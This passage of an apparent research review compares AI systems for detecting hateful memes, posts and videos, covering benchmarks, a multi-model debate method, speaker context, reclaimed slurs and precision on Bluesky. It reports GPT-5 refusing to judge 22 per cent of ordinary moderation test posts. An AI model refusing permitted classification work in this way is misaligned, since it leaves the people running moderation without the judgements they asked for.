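BERT had the highest Normal score of the unaided systems, 85.5 per cent, but its Hard score is what one would expect from a program that rarely flags anything in these groups. Its Normal score is also odd, because only about 170 of the 289 Normal posts in the full test set have harmless text, yet BERT got 247 right. So it must have let through at least 77 posts whose text is hateful on its own, without seeing the pictures that make them harmless. BERT had trained on 4,391 other posts from the same benchmark, and it may have learned the style of the captions in harmless posts. Adding an image model to BERT made almost no difference in either group.

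GPT-4o is closer to the opposite extreme, flagging 60 per cent of the harmless Normal posts, and its Hard score is only nine points above random flagging. Still, it did more than flag anything sensitive. It missed 26 of the test set's 462 hateful posts, so even if all 26 were in the Hard group, it flagged at least 77 of the hundred or so posts that are hateful only when text and picture are combined. It made 38 mistakes on Easy posts, so it flagged at most 38 of the 361 posts in which nothing is hateful. Both kinds of post have a harmless text and a harmless picture, so a program that judged the parts separately could not have told them apart.

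Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best without help. It was less quick than GPT-4o to flag content as hateful, and it scored 30 points above the random baseline on Hard.

GPT-5-mini scored 12.4 per cent on Hard, worse than always answering yes or always answering no, and close to the program that flags any post with a hateful part. But when Sun and colleagues asked it to name the category of hate, if any, instead of answering yes or no, its score on the same posts rose to 49.1 per cent. The same change raised GPT-5's score from 24.8 to 69.2 per cent. The yes-or-no scores evidently depend on how the question was put, so they don't establish the limit of what these models can detect.

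GPT-5 also refused to judge 259 of the 1,178 test posts (22 per cent) in the yes-or-no task. Sun and colleagues left these out of its scores, so the baselines above are only a rough guide for GPT-5. A real platform would still have to decide what to do with the refused posts. In the category task, GPT-5 refused to judge 44 of the 66 Hard posts that are harmless despite having a hateful text and a hateful picture, so flagging every refused post would wrongly flag many that use hostile material for harmless purposes.

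### Prosecutor, defender and judge

Sun and colleagues propose a staged debate between language models as a remedy. A model prompted to act as a prosecutor first scans the post for open signs of hate, such as slurs or threats. If it finds any, it writes a short accusation, a second model writes one reply as defence counsel, and a third gives a verdict as judge. This track is for posts where the main question is context, such as whether somebody is quoting a slur to condemn it.

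If the scan finds no open hate, the prosecutor looks again for stereotypes, allusions and metaphors, and the case ends if there are none. Otherwise the prosecutor and the defender argue for up to three rounds before the judge decides. The prompts tell the prosecutor to be "hyper-vigilant" and let it list up to three suspicious cues, while the defender must rely on concrete evidence and concede points that it can't rebut. The judge receives the post and the whole argument, and calls the post hateful if at least one cue is still credible.

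In the roses example, GPT-4o on its own took the caption as an ordinary remark about plants. In the debate, the prosecutor connected the weeds with people who aren't white, the defender objected that the caption never mentions race, and the judge sided with the prosecutor. For the post condemning a transphobic meme, GPT-4o on its own flagged the post because of the meme's threat, but in the debate the defender pointed to the caption and the judge let the post stand.

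The debate raised GPT-4o's score from 39.5 to 77.1 per cent on Normal and from 61.5 to 78.8 on Hard. Had it only made GPT-4o more reluctant to flag posts, the Hard score would have fallen. GPT-5 reached 87.2 on Normal and 69.1 on Hard, and its refusals dropped to 7 per cent. However, the debate reduced the share of all hateful posts that GPT-4o caught from 94 to 86 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised fewer false alarms but missed more hate, leaving its F1 almost unchanged, at 79.8 compared with 80.2 before.

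In all these runs, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus played both prosecutor and defender. The named model acted only as the judge, so "GPT-5 with debate" means GPT-5 ruling on arguments that Qwen wrote. Tests with different pairings suggest that the judge matters more than the debaters. In the category task, a strong judge with weak debaters got 73.8 per cent, while a weak judge with strong debaters got 70.3. Strong models in both roles got 80.0. Holding a full debate over every post, without the initial scan, lowered the figure to 74.5, which Sun and colleagues attribute to over-interpretation of openly hateful posts.

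The debate procedure helped much less on Hateful Memes. GPT-5-mini rose by 17 points on H-VLI as a whole, from 67.6 to 84.5 per cent, but by just over one point on 1,000 Hateful Memes test items, from 75.8 to 77.1. GPT-4o gained a point and a half on a smaller set. H-VLI deliberately contains many posts whose overall meaning differs from what their parts suggest, and the debate suits that kind of post. How much it would help on ordinary content depends on how common such posts are.

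The debate also needs eight model calls for a post that goes through all three rounds, compared with one for a plain judgement. Of the 361 non-hateful posts, 156 went to the full debate.

### How far to trust these scores

H-VLI is partly synthetic. Its real posts come from an older Twitter collection that researchers gathered by searching for hateful keywords, so the collection had few posts with harmless-looking text. Sun and colleagues filled the gap with captions written by Qwen3-VL-Plus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Hard posts that are hateful only when text and picture are combined, they collected texts based on stereotypes or metaphors, had Gemini 2.5 Pro paraphrase them, and paired them at random with pictures associated with the targeted group. A model might do well on such posts by flagging any disparaging remark next to a picture of a minority, which is a much cruder skill than working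 out an allusion. Some of the captions may also be hateful enough for a good language model to flag without the picture.

Gemini 2.5 Pro might have had an advantage on captions it wrote itself. But Qwen3-VL-Plus also wrote captions for the benchmark and scored only 31.5 per cent on Hard, so writing captions doesn't guarantee a high score.

Three graduate students judged each post as a whole, but they saw separate labels for its text and picture, with reasons, that models from the Qwen family had produced. To check whether these hints mattered, Sun and colleagues had the same annotators label 500 new posts without them. Agreement between annotators was about the same, at 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The hints therefore seem to have had little effect on agreement, but they could still have changed the answers by moving all three annotators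 in the same direction. Any mistake in the models' separate labels also puts a post in the wrong group.

The final agreement of 0.94 is high because the researchers discarded the disputed posts. Of the 8,438 posts that passed the quality check, they dropped 2,593 for lack of consensus and another 276 because the annotators' verdict didn't match the caption's intended label. This makes the test cleaner but excludes posts on which reasonable people disagree, many of which moderators have to judge.

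Newer models have also replaced all the general models in the comparison (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and each score comes from a single run. The low scores show how those models responded to particular prompts, and they shouldn't be used to predict how current models will perform. The baselines will still apply to future models.

### General models against specialised ones

The evidence for specialised models is strongest on HarMeme, a collection of 3,544 memes about COVID-19 that annotators labelled harmful or harmless. Sharma and Patil's classifier, trained on these memes, reached 88.0 per cent accuracy. The best of the leading general models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reportedly got 78.8 per cent on the 354 test memes. BERT, trained on HarMeme's captions without the pictures, got 75.8 per cent, a difference of only about ten memes.

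The specialised models look less dominant on Sharma and Patil's own benchmark, MemeCF, which tests harm and hate separately. On harm, their classifier beat Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter general model from Google with no training on the task, by 86.9 to 62.7 per cent. On hate, the scores were 71.4 and 70.4 per cent. HarMeme measures harm, a broader and vaguer category than hate, and a model trained on it has had the chance to learn where its annotators drew the line. Specialised training may therefore help on HarMeme more because it teaches the annotators' definition of harm than because it improves recognition of hateful memes.

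Specialised classifiers also perform poorly on memes unlike those they were trained on. When Sharma and Patil trained four of them on hateful memes about LGBTQ+ people and tested them on the Hateful Memes dataset, accuracy ranged from 54.6 to 61.1 per cent. Both datasets are used to test hate detection, but their memes look different and attack different groups. Xu and colleagues' general model scored 63.4 per cent on Hateful Memes before any fine-tuning. A platform that can't predict what new memes will look like has some reason to prefer the general model, even if a specialised one would be more accurate on familiar memes.

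The best results come from general models turned into specialists, such as Xu and colleagues' model, which scored 83.5 per cent. A system built on a general model about ten times as large, with 72 billion parameters and no training on the memes, scored 75.8 per cent. Size made little difference among the smallest models. Without training on the memes, versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 63.1 and 63.4 per cent. Training on labels alone added 9 points to the smaller model's score and 12 to the larger's.

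The sceptics are right that training on the task still helps, at least for the models in these studies. But the models with the best results on Hateful Memes were general models that were then trained on the task, so the evidence for training also supports starting from a general model. The clearest advantage of a purely specialist model is its lower cost.

### The picture or the larger language model?

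The gain from adding the picture to the text seems to depend heavily on the benchmark. On HarMeme, classifiers built on CLIP, a small model that links images with text, scored 75.8 per cent with only the text, 74.2 with only the picture and 84.6 with both. Among the early systems on Hateful Memes, combining text and picture added about eight points over BERT. On H-VLI, it added one point overall and none on the Hard posts. Small classifiers that receive both text and picture don't necessarily learn to relate them.

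A better language model helps even without pictures, as the comparison with AutoMod showed, and that may explain part of the gap between BERT and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Hard posts. We can't tell how large this effect is from the H-VLI results, because BERT is the only text-only system in them. Kmainasi and colleagues also tested only small classifiers on the captions alone, so neither study tested a large model on the captions without the pictures.

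Researchers could make this comparison at little expense by running a general model and a small trained classifier on the same posts, with and without the picture. The difference between the general model's two runs would show how much the picture helps it, and the difference between the two models on text alone would show the value of the larger language model. If the general model with the picture did much better than either difference would predict, the benefit would come from the combination, as its supporters claim. Another run with information about the speaker or background in the prompt would show whether the model also lacked context.

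The choice of posts matters as much as the design. The posts should be real ones, written after the models' training data ends, because Hateful Memes has been public since 2020 and newer models may have trained on copies of it. The annotators should not see any model's judgments. Each hateful post should be paired with a harmless version that differs only in its picture or only in its caption, and a system should get credit only for judging both correctly. A program that always gives the same answer would then score zero, and random guessing would score at most 25 per cent.

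Every system should also run at the same false-alarm rate, so that a model doesn't appear better just because it flags more posts. If the general model did nearly as well without the pictures as with them, its improvement over the older filters would come mostly from how it handles language.

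## Can models use the speaker, the conversation and background knowledge?

A picture is part of the post, so a platform always has it. Other context lies outside the post, in the thread, the author's profile or the reader's general knowledge. A model may not receive that context, may ignore it, or may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Background knowledge

Brook and Markov tried to pass a large model's general knowledge on to a small classifier, which has much less of it. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write a short background note on each post, covering the people and events the post mentioned and any implied meanings. The prompt didn't mention hate speech, so that the note would not simply label the post as hateful or not. The classifier then received the note together with the post.

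The classifier works on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Brook and Markov tried four ways of adding the note:

- joining it to the end of the post and converting both into one list
- converting the post and the note separately and placing the two lists side by side
- blending the note's list into the post partway through the conversion
- having Gemini rewrite the post so that it included the background

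They tested each method on the tweets that ElSherief and colleagues collected and on MAMI, a set of about 11,000 memes, half of them misogynous. For comparison, they tried adding information from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and asking Gemini directly for a verdict. The table gives the macro F1 scores.

| What the classifier received | Tweets | Memes |
|---|---|---|
| Post alone | 0.72 | 0.79 |
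| Note joined to the post | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Post and note converted separately | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Note blended in during conversion | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Post rewritten with the background | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Post plus ConceptNet | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| No classifier, Gemini decides | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Keeping the post and the note separate worked best, with gains of 3 points on tweets and 6 on memes. The notes were more than four times as long as the tweets, so a single representation of both may reflect the note more than the post.

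The gain on tweets is modest, since ConceptNet came within a point of the best result. The 6-point gain on memes is larger, but some of it may not come from background knowledge. In the "post alone" condition, the classifier received the meme's words and a description of its picture, whereas Gemini had the meme itself when it wrote the note and could have included visual details missing from the description. When Gemini classified the posts itself, it did slightly better than the classifier on memes. It did worse on tweets, perhaps because the classifier had learned in training what that dataset's annotators counted as hateful.

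Background notes can also mislead the classifier. With them, it missed 158 hateful tweets that it had caught without them and flagged 187 harmless ones that it had let through, together about 8 per cent of the test set. One missed tweet was a blunt call to kill all Christians, which looked more like a description when accompanied by a long explanation. One wrongly flagged tweet warned people against becoming a "groyper", a follower of an American far-right movement, and its note explained what groypers believe.

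Sometimes the note itself was wrong. One meme showed Bill Cosby, whom many women have accused of drugging and assaulting them, with a joke about a drink. Gemini mistook him for the father in the sitcom *Family Matters* and described the meme as a warning against overindulgence. The classifier then did not flag it.

### The conversation

*Context Matters* (2025) reports that using the surrounding conversation greatly improves detection of abusive replies. Brook and Markov list earlier studies in which adding previous comments or the title of the news article under discussion raised F1 by 2 to 6 points.

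Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, found almost no gain from giving models the comment that a reply answered. They collected 7,388 replies in English and Danish, each with that comment. Annotators marked whether each reply was hateful, whether it was constructive, and whether it agreed with the comment. The researchers then trained several models with and without the comment. The best model reached an average F1 of 81.6 per cent from the reply alone and 82.0 per cent with both.

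It is surprising that the comment added so little, because agreement is hard to judge without knowing what the reply agrees with. In an average over three labels, a gain on one may also be cancelled out by a loss on another. The collection isn't a demanding test of context-dependent hate. Most of it is political arguments on Twitter, and the definition of hate includes degrading people over their politics. So many of the hateful replies are probably open insults that can be recognised without the thread.

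The labels can be a bigger problem than the model. Brook and Markov describe an experiment by Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), who had annotators relabel an existing dataset with the conversation in view. The share of posts marked abusive fell from 18 to 10 per cent, so many more posts changed from abusive to not abusive than the reverse. Most hate speech datasets consist of isolated posts, so a model that used the thread correctly would be marked wrong on them whenever the thread changed the right answer.

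However, in Menini and colleagues' 2021 experiment, a classifier that received the conversation did worse than one without it, even though the new labels took the conversation into account. Those classifiers, like Dencker and colleagues' models, were small and specialised. Larger general models might use threads better, but Majumdar and colleagues left the threads out when they tested such models on Bluesky posts.

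### The speaker

A model can learn who is speaking from a direct statement or infer it from the way the person writes. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested both with four language models and 3,000 sentences, a fifth of them hateful. To state the speaker's identity directly, they put a phrase such as "The Indian person said" before each sentence. To imply it, they had a small model, Llama 3 8B, rewrite the sentence in British, Indian, Singaporean, Jamaican or African-American English. They counted how often the models' verdicts changed.

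GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate of the four, changed its verdict on about 2 per cent of sentences when the prompt stated an ethnicity and on 8 to 11 per cent when the dialect implied one. Llama 3 8B changed its verdict on 12 to 24 per cent, depending on the ethnicity and the method.

Some of these changes are plainly errors. Llama 3 8B judged a harmless sentence about putting something back after a procedure not hateful, then called it hateful when it was rewritten in a caricature of African-American speech. Others may have occurred because the rewriting changed the meaning. The British version turned a sentence about wanting to shoot children into one about giving them a "bashing", a milder threat, and the verdict changed to "not hateful". The figures for dialect therefore mix the effects of apparent identity and changes in content. The direct version keeps the wording, but it turns the sentence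 into a quotation, and people often quote hateful remarks to report or condemn them. A comparison with a neutral phrase such as "The person said" would have shown how much of the effect came from the quotation.

Malik and colleagues count every change as a fault. This is reasonable for their sentences because few seem to depend on the speaker for their meaning, but it means the test can detect only misuse of identity, not proper use.

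A conjoint experiment can measure both. Survey researchers use this method to measure how much each feature of an item affects people's choices. They create many versions of the item by setting every feature at random, show people two versions at a time and ask them to choose one. Suppose the items are posts, and the features are the author's identity, the slur and the topic. Because researchers randomise each feature separately, posts by Black authors contain the same mix of slurs and topics, on average, as posts by white authors. If people pick 40 per cent of the Black authors' posts and 55 per cent of the white authors' posts as more likely to break the rules, the 15-point gap is the effect of the author's identity. Researchers can show a model the same pairs and compare its gap with the human one.

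*AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (Davidson, 2025) used this design with 210,000 artificial posts, shown as images that looked like screenshots. The posts varied in the user's identity, the use of slurs and swearing, the topic and the engagement figures. Each of 1,854 American adults saw 15 pairs and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a policy resembling Twitter's. Three models that reason in writing before they answer (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4) judged the same pairs.

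Davidson compares effort, not the effect of each feature, by measuring how many seconds people took on each pair of posts and how many reasoning tokens the models produced. The models reasoned more about pairs that took people longer. One standard deviation more reasoning by a model was associated with a little over one extra second of human time, compared with a median human time of 11.2 seconds. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer and all three models used over one standard deviation more tokens.

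Davidson also examined Gemini's written reasoning. When two posts were equally offensive, Gemini typically wrote that both broke the policy, then considered other factors, sometimes including the user's identity. This suggests that a model may use identity to choose between posts when their wording isn't enough to decide. But the paper does not report how often identity changed the choice, or in which direction.

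Davidson suggests that long reasoning could be used to flag cases for human review. That would help with posts that are difficult for the model, but not with coded posts that it misclassifies as innocent remarks.

### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a good test of whether a model can use the speaker's identity. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general language models, four systems built for moderation and the older Perspective API. They used 300 posts containing the n-word, the b-word or the f-word (here the homophobic slur), each labelled by at least five members of the relevant community. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the community, then label the slur reclaimed if it expressed pride or camaraderie and derogatory if it expressed neither.

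The systems agreed poorly with the majority of annotators. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement, they scored between -0.10 and 0.30 overall, and nearly all scored below zero on the n-word. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59 per cent of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better than that, and only with a longer prompt. WildGuard, built mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

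The prompts explain some of this. The short prompt asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory but gave no information about the author, so the models had a harder question than the annotators, who knew what to assume about the author. The longer prompt defined both terms and told the models to assume the author was a member of the community. With it, F1 on reclaimed posts rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat.

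Chance and Chang conclude that definitions in a prompt cannot supply the judgement the task needs. They point out that, with the longer prompt, the models' explanations repeated words from the definitions, and even used words from the definition of "reclaimed" when explaining why a use was derogatory. But the longer prompt added the author's identity and the definitions at the same time, so the results leave open the possibility that the identity alone would have helped.

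Google's ShieldGemma also did better than Chance and Chang's summary suggests. When they added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed language was allowed, its average violation score fell by 0.13 on reclaimed posts and 0.06 on derogatory ones. The score fell about twice as far on the reclaimed posts, as it should have, though they describe the drop as uniform.

The labels are unreliable because the annotators often disagreed. The posts come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which recruited annotators through professional networks for Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women in AI. Agreement among them was only 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Another member of the community would probably have matched the majority on the n-word little better than the models did. Interviews suggested that the annotators disagreed partly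 because of their personal histories. This doesn't excuse a system that flags every reclaimed post, but it does mean that knowing the author's group often won't be enough to tell what the author meant.

Chance and colleagues also asked the annotators whether they would report each post if a community member had written it, and if an outsider had. For the n-word and the f-word, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers about outsiders, so in practice it scored community members' posts much as if outsiders had written them.

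### When people and systems disagree

People from different countries also disagree about what is hateful. *Multi3Hate* (2024) contains 300 memes in five languages (English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin), labelled by annotators from different cultural backgrounds. On average, the labels from two countries matched on 74 per cent of the memes, and those from the United States and India matched on only 67 per cent. Randomly chosen groups of annotators agreed significantly more often, so these differences aren't just labelling noise.

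Five multimodal models of that time matched the American labels best, even when the meme and the prompt were both in another country's main language. Translating a prompt into Hindi evidently didn't make a model apply Indian standards. Newer models may be better at applying a particular country's standards when told to, but a platform still has to decide whose standards to use.

Another approach is to check whether a model reflects the range of human opinion. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, did this with 300 TikTok posts about a 2024 state election in Germany, all of which TikTok had removed. For questions on which annotators often disagreed, such as whether a post was intolerant, they used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between two shares:

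$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m_i - h_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of posts, $h_i$ is the share of annotators who called post *i* intolerant, and $m_i$ is the share of the model's five runs that did so. If three of five annotators called a post intolerant and the model did so in all five runs, the post adds (1 - 0.6)² = 0.16. If the model did so in three of its five runs, the post adds nothing. Lower scores are better.

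On intolerance, the middle-sized model did best in both families that Ruiz and colleagues tested. Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.37 in its smallest version, 0.17 in the middle one and 0.31 in the largest, where lower is better. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL scored 0.23, 0.12 and 0.20. A program that put the share at one half for every post could never score worse than 0.25, so the largest Gemma model did worse than that program would have. But the largest Qwen model did best on the other two disputed questions, which concerned types of entertainment. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may also make them too confident on questions that divide people.

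Commercial systems also disagree with one another. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences built from templates. The hateful sentences combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call to act. The other sentences were neutral or positive. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. Sentences about Christians averaged 0.59 from Perspective and 0.97 from Mistral.

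The systems disagree less than their scores suggest, because they use their scales differently. Mistral's service flags a sentence at about 0.63 and OpenAI's at about 0.40, so two different scores can lead to the same decision. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech, so some of the variation reflects differences in which groups the models treat as protected, especially "woke people" and others whom many policies leave unprotected. A platform that put its own policy in the prompt might get more consistent answers.

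For sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people", with slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of 0.86 to 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service gave 0.02 to 0.14. Either could be right, depending on who is talking. With no speaker specified, Claude in effect scored the sentences as if the speaker were hostile, and OpenAI's service scored them by their friendly tone. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which scores were closer to human opinion, but the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that the researchers are now making that comparison.

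### Context inside a video

A video includes some of its own context, such as the speaker's tone of voice, the music, and what happened a minute earlier. For *ImpliHateVid*, Rehman, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) collected 2,009 videos from BitChute and Odysee, two lightly moderated sites. They labelled 509 as implicit hate, 500 as explicit hate and 1,000 as harmless, then trained a system on the videos' speech transcripts, images and sound.

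Sound was the most useful single source for detecting implicit hate, with an F1 of 45.8 per cent, compared with about 30 for the transcript and 31 for the images. Each pair of sources did worse than sound alone, but all three together reached 66.1. For explicit hate, however, all three scored 57.0, below the 67.0 of sound and images without the transcript. Averaged over the three classes, all three sources scored 69.2 and the best pair 61.7, a smaller gain than for implicit hate.

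General models did very badly in the same comparison. GPT-4o, given only the transcripts, found about 4 per cent of the implicitly hateful videos, and GPT-4, given the videos, found about 3 per cent. Rehman and colleagues blame noisy transcripts. The set-up may also have been at fault. GPT-4 flagged every video when the prompt asked only whether it was hateful, so its low score under the other prompt isn't a fair test of the model.

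Sun, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training-Free Multimodal Hate Localisation with Large Language Models*, got better results from general models. Their system, LELA, also finds where in a video the hate occurs, so a human reviewer would not have to watch all of it. Separate models turn the speech, images, on-screen text, music and action into written descriptions. A language model combines the speech with each of the other descriptions and gives each combination a score from 0 to 1. The highest score becomes the score for that moment.

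With speech alone, LELA ranked hateful moments above harmless ones 68.3 per cent of the time. Adding images raised this to 68.9, on-screen text to 71.5, music to 71.8 and a description of the action to 72.3. Changing the instructions made more difference than adding these sources. Asking directly for a score gave 56.5 per cent, but defining hateful content and telling the model to act as a moderator raised that to 65.8. LELA is still well behind trained systems. On one collection its accuracy was 71.5 per cent, while the best trained system reached 87.8.

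LELA pairs every source with speech but never pairs the images with the on-screen text. A silent video that showed the skunk picture and its caption together would get past it for the same reason the meme gets past separate text and image filters.

### Is it fair to act on who the speaker seems to be?

If a platform decides who may use a word by their race or sexuality, it treats people differently in a way that anti-discrimination rules exist to prevent. It would also have to work out users' identities, which most users don't state. A model that guessed them from dialect or a photograph would make mistakes and collect sensitive information without users' consent. Malik and colleagues' results show the risk of using identity, since apparent ethnicity changed verdicts even on harmless sentences. An abuser could also claim a false identity to avoid removal.

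Defenders of using the speaker's identity reply that it is evidence of what the words mean. Courts and friends also consider who said something when they interpret it. Ignoring the speaker also leads to unequal treatment, because a rule that removes every use of a slur most affects the people who have reclaimed it. Chance and Chang found that systems did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities.

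The objection is strong against guessing a person's identity, such as inferring from their vocabulary that they are gay, and much weaker against using what they have chosen to say. If someone's post or profile states that they are gay, a model that takes this into account when they joke about being gay is only reading the post properly. Some harmless posts by people who don't want to declare their identity would still come down. Impostors could also claim to belong to a group, though that would not excuse a post whose target and tone are clearly hostile.

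Chance and Chang recommend sending posts to human reviewers when the judgment depends on the speaker's identity. Human review has limits, though, because their annotators disagreed with each other, and a second community member might well reverse the first one's decision. For such posts, leaving the word up unless other evidence shows hostility may be fairer than trying to determine the author's identity.

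### How to find out

A conjoint experiment on posts whose meaning depends on context could settle most of this. Researchers would independently vary the author's stated identity, the thread and the background note for real posts, including versions with none of them. Members of the affected groups and outsiders would label each version, and the researchers would keep the full spread of their answers. Several current models would then judge the same versions under the same written policy.

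The researchers could then compare how much each piece of context changed the models' judgements with how much it changed people's. If stating that an author is Black lowered the share of people who called a post hateful from 70 to 30 per cent, a good model's judgement should shift by about the same amount. If its judgement did not change, the model would not be using the information about the speaker.

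The experiment would also need harmless posts whose meaning doesn't depend on the author, such as a remark about lunch. If a model's verdict on those posts changed with the author, that would be discrimination, and the objectors would be right about that model. Replacing the real thread or background note with an irrelevant one of the same length would show whether a model was using the information or only reacting to extra text.

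## Do the gains hold on a live platform?

About half of the memes in some benchmarks are hateful, whereas nearly everything posted on a real platform is harmless. When violations are rare, a model that rarely errs on a balanced test can still produce more wrong flags than right ones. The Bluesky test by Majumdar and colleagues comes closest to showing how much this matters, because part of it keeps the platform's natural mix of posts.

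### Four groups of Bluesky posts

Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 posts from 2025 in four groups of 1,000. The random group is a uniform sample of all public Bluesky posts. The moderated group contains posts that Bluesky's own moderation service had labelled, with equal numbers for each of nine labels. For the near-moderated group, they searched 40 million other posts for the unlabelled post closest in meaning to each moderated one. The safe group comes from verified accounts of news organisations, universities, governments and similar bodies.

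Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements.

| Group | Violating, according to the researchers | Labelled by Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Moderated | 83.7% | 100% |
| Near-moderated | 34.6% | 0% |
| Safe | 0% | 0% |

More than a third of the near-moderated posts broke the rules, but Bluesky hadn't labelled them. Bluesky therefore misses many posts very similar to ones it has acted on. The same share can't be assumed for unlabelled posts in general, because the near-moderated posts were chosen for their resemblance to violations.

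The human labels are less certain for hate than for other violations. In the random group, the two researchers initially disagreed about 31 posts, more than the 27 they finally judged to be violations. Across the benchmark, most disagreements were about rudeness, threats and "intolerance", Bluesky's label for discrimination against protected groups.

### Why detailed rules reduced flagging

Majumdar and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They gave each model four versions of the policy: the label definitions alone, the definitions with the reasons behind them, the definitions with detailed rules, and all three together. The detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25 per cent.

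The rules for rudeness show how this can happen. The one-sentence definition covers crude language and disrespectful comments, so it includes a post swearing about a cancelled train. The detailed rule would allow that post because it exempts crude language about a situation, object or experience if it doesn't attack anyone.

Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the two best open models, gave the same verdict on 95 to 96 per cent of random posts under every version of the policy. Another 1 to 2 per cent went from flagged to unflagged when the prompt included the reasons, and stayed unflagged. That is only 10 to 20 posts in a thousand, but a thousand random posts contain only 27 violations, so removing that many false alarms raises precision a great deal.

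This is weaker evidence about hate than about nudity or gore. For sexual and violent images, the language model Claude Sonnet drafted long lists of detailed rules from the documentation of Hive, Bluesky's image classifier. Bluesky publishes no comparable guidance for intolerance, so the prompt had only three sentences on it. The instructions are to consider cultural context and allow harsh criticism of ideas, with no list of stereotypes, symbols or codes. They could help a model avoid flagging political arguments, but wouldn't help it recognise a dog whistle.

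Models also interpret the same rules differently. Gemma 4 labelled the sentence "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie" a threat, while Qwen 3.5 allowed it as political opinion, and each quoted policy passages in support. When two of the researchers judged which model had decided such cases better, their agreement score was only 0.27, where 0 is chance. In a case study of Facebook's hate speech policy, Keydar, Mor and colleagues also find a gap between rule-based policies and how AI enforces them.

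Gemini did about as well when shown past decisions instead of detailed rules, with an F1 of 0.59 on random posts compared with 0.60. When the examples were the labelled and safe posts most similar to the post under review, the models flagged an average of 28.7 per cent of harmless random posts, compared with 13.6 per cent when they were typical examples of each label. Many of the extra flags were for rudeness. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the models were matching superficial features of the wording or picture.

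### What the scores mean in posts

The table gives the scores on the random group with the full policy. The last three columns convert them into approximate post counts, assuming that 27 of the 1,000 posts violate the policy.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Caught | Missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 18 | 9 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 18 | 9 | 25 |
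| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 17 | 10 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 16 | 11 | 35 |
| Bluesky's deployed system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 3 | 24 | 0 |

Gemini caught about six times as many violating posts as the deployed system but wrongly flagged 15 posts. Its F1 was nearly three times as high.

Such small numbers make the size of the lead uncertain. With 27 violating posts, a measured recall of 0.67 could reflect a true recall from about 0.48 to 0.81. The counts for the deployed system also vary. Its recall of 0.12 implies that it caught three posts, but Majumdar and colleagues elsewhere report that it labelled 0.6 per cent of the random group, which is six posts. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, an audit by some of the same researchers, gives its recall as 0.222, or six out of 27. With that recall and perfect precision, its F1 would be 0.36, and Gemini's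 would be less than twice that. On either count, the deployed system missed more than three quarters of the violating posts.

In a million posts with the same mix, 27,000 would be violating. Gemini would catch about 18,000 of them, miss 9,000 and flag about 15,000 harmless posts. The deployed system would catch about 3,000. It probably wouldn't keep its perfect precision, which was measured on only a handful of posts. The researchers rejected about 16 per cent of the labels in the moderated group, and at that rate 3,000 correct labels would come with about 600 wrong ones.

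Gemini's 15 wrong flags are only about 1.5 per cent of the 973 harmless posts, so it judged more than 98 per cent of harmless posts correctly. Precision is still only 0.55 because there are so many harmless posts to get wrong. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, $R$ the recall and $f$ the share of harmless posts that the system flags, then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With Gemini's recall and an $f$ of 1.5 per cent, precision would be 0.98 if half of all posts were violating, as on a balanced benchmark. At a prevalence of 2.7 per cent, it would be 0.55. If one post in a thousand were violating, it would be 0.04, and the model would flag about 23 harmless posts for every violating post it caught.

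The last case is the most relevant to hate, which is only one of the violations that make up the 2.7 per cent. A model checking only for hate would raise fewer false alarms than one checking for every violation. But even with a tenth as many false alarms, its precision would be about 0.30 if one post in a thousand were hateful. To reach a precision of 0.90 at the same recall, it could flag no more than one harmless post in about 13,000.

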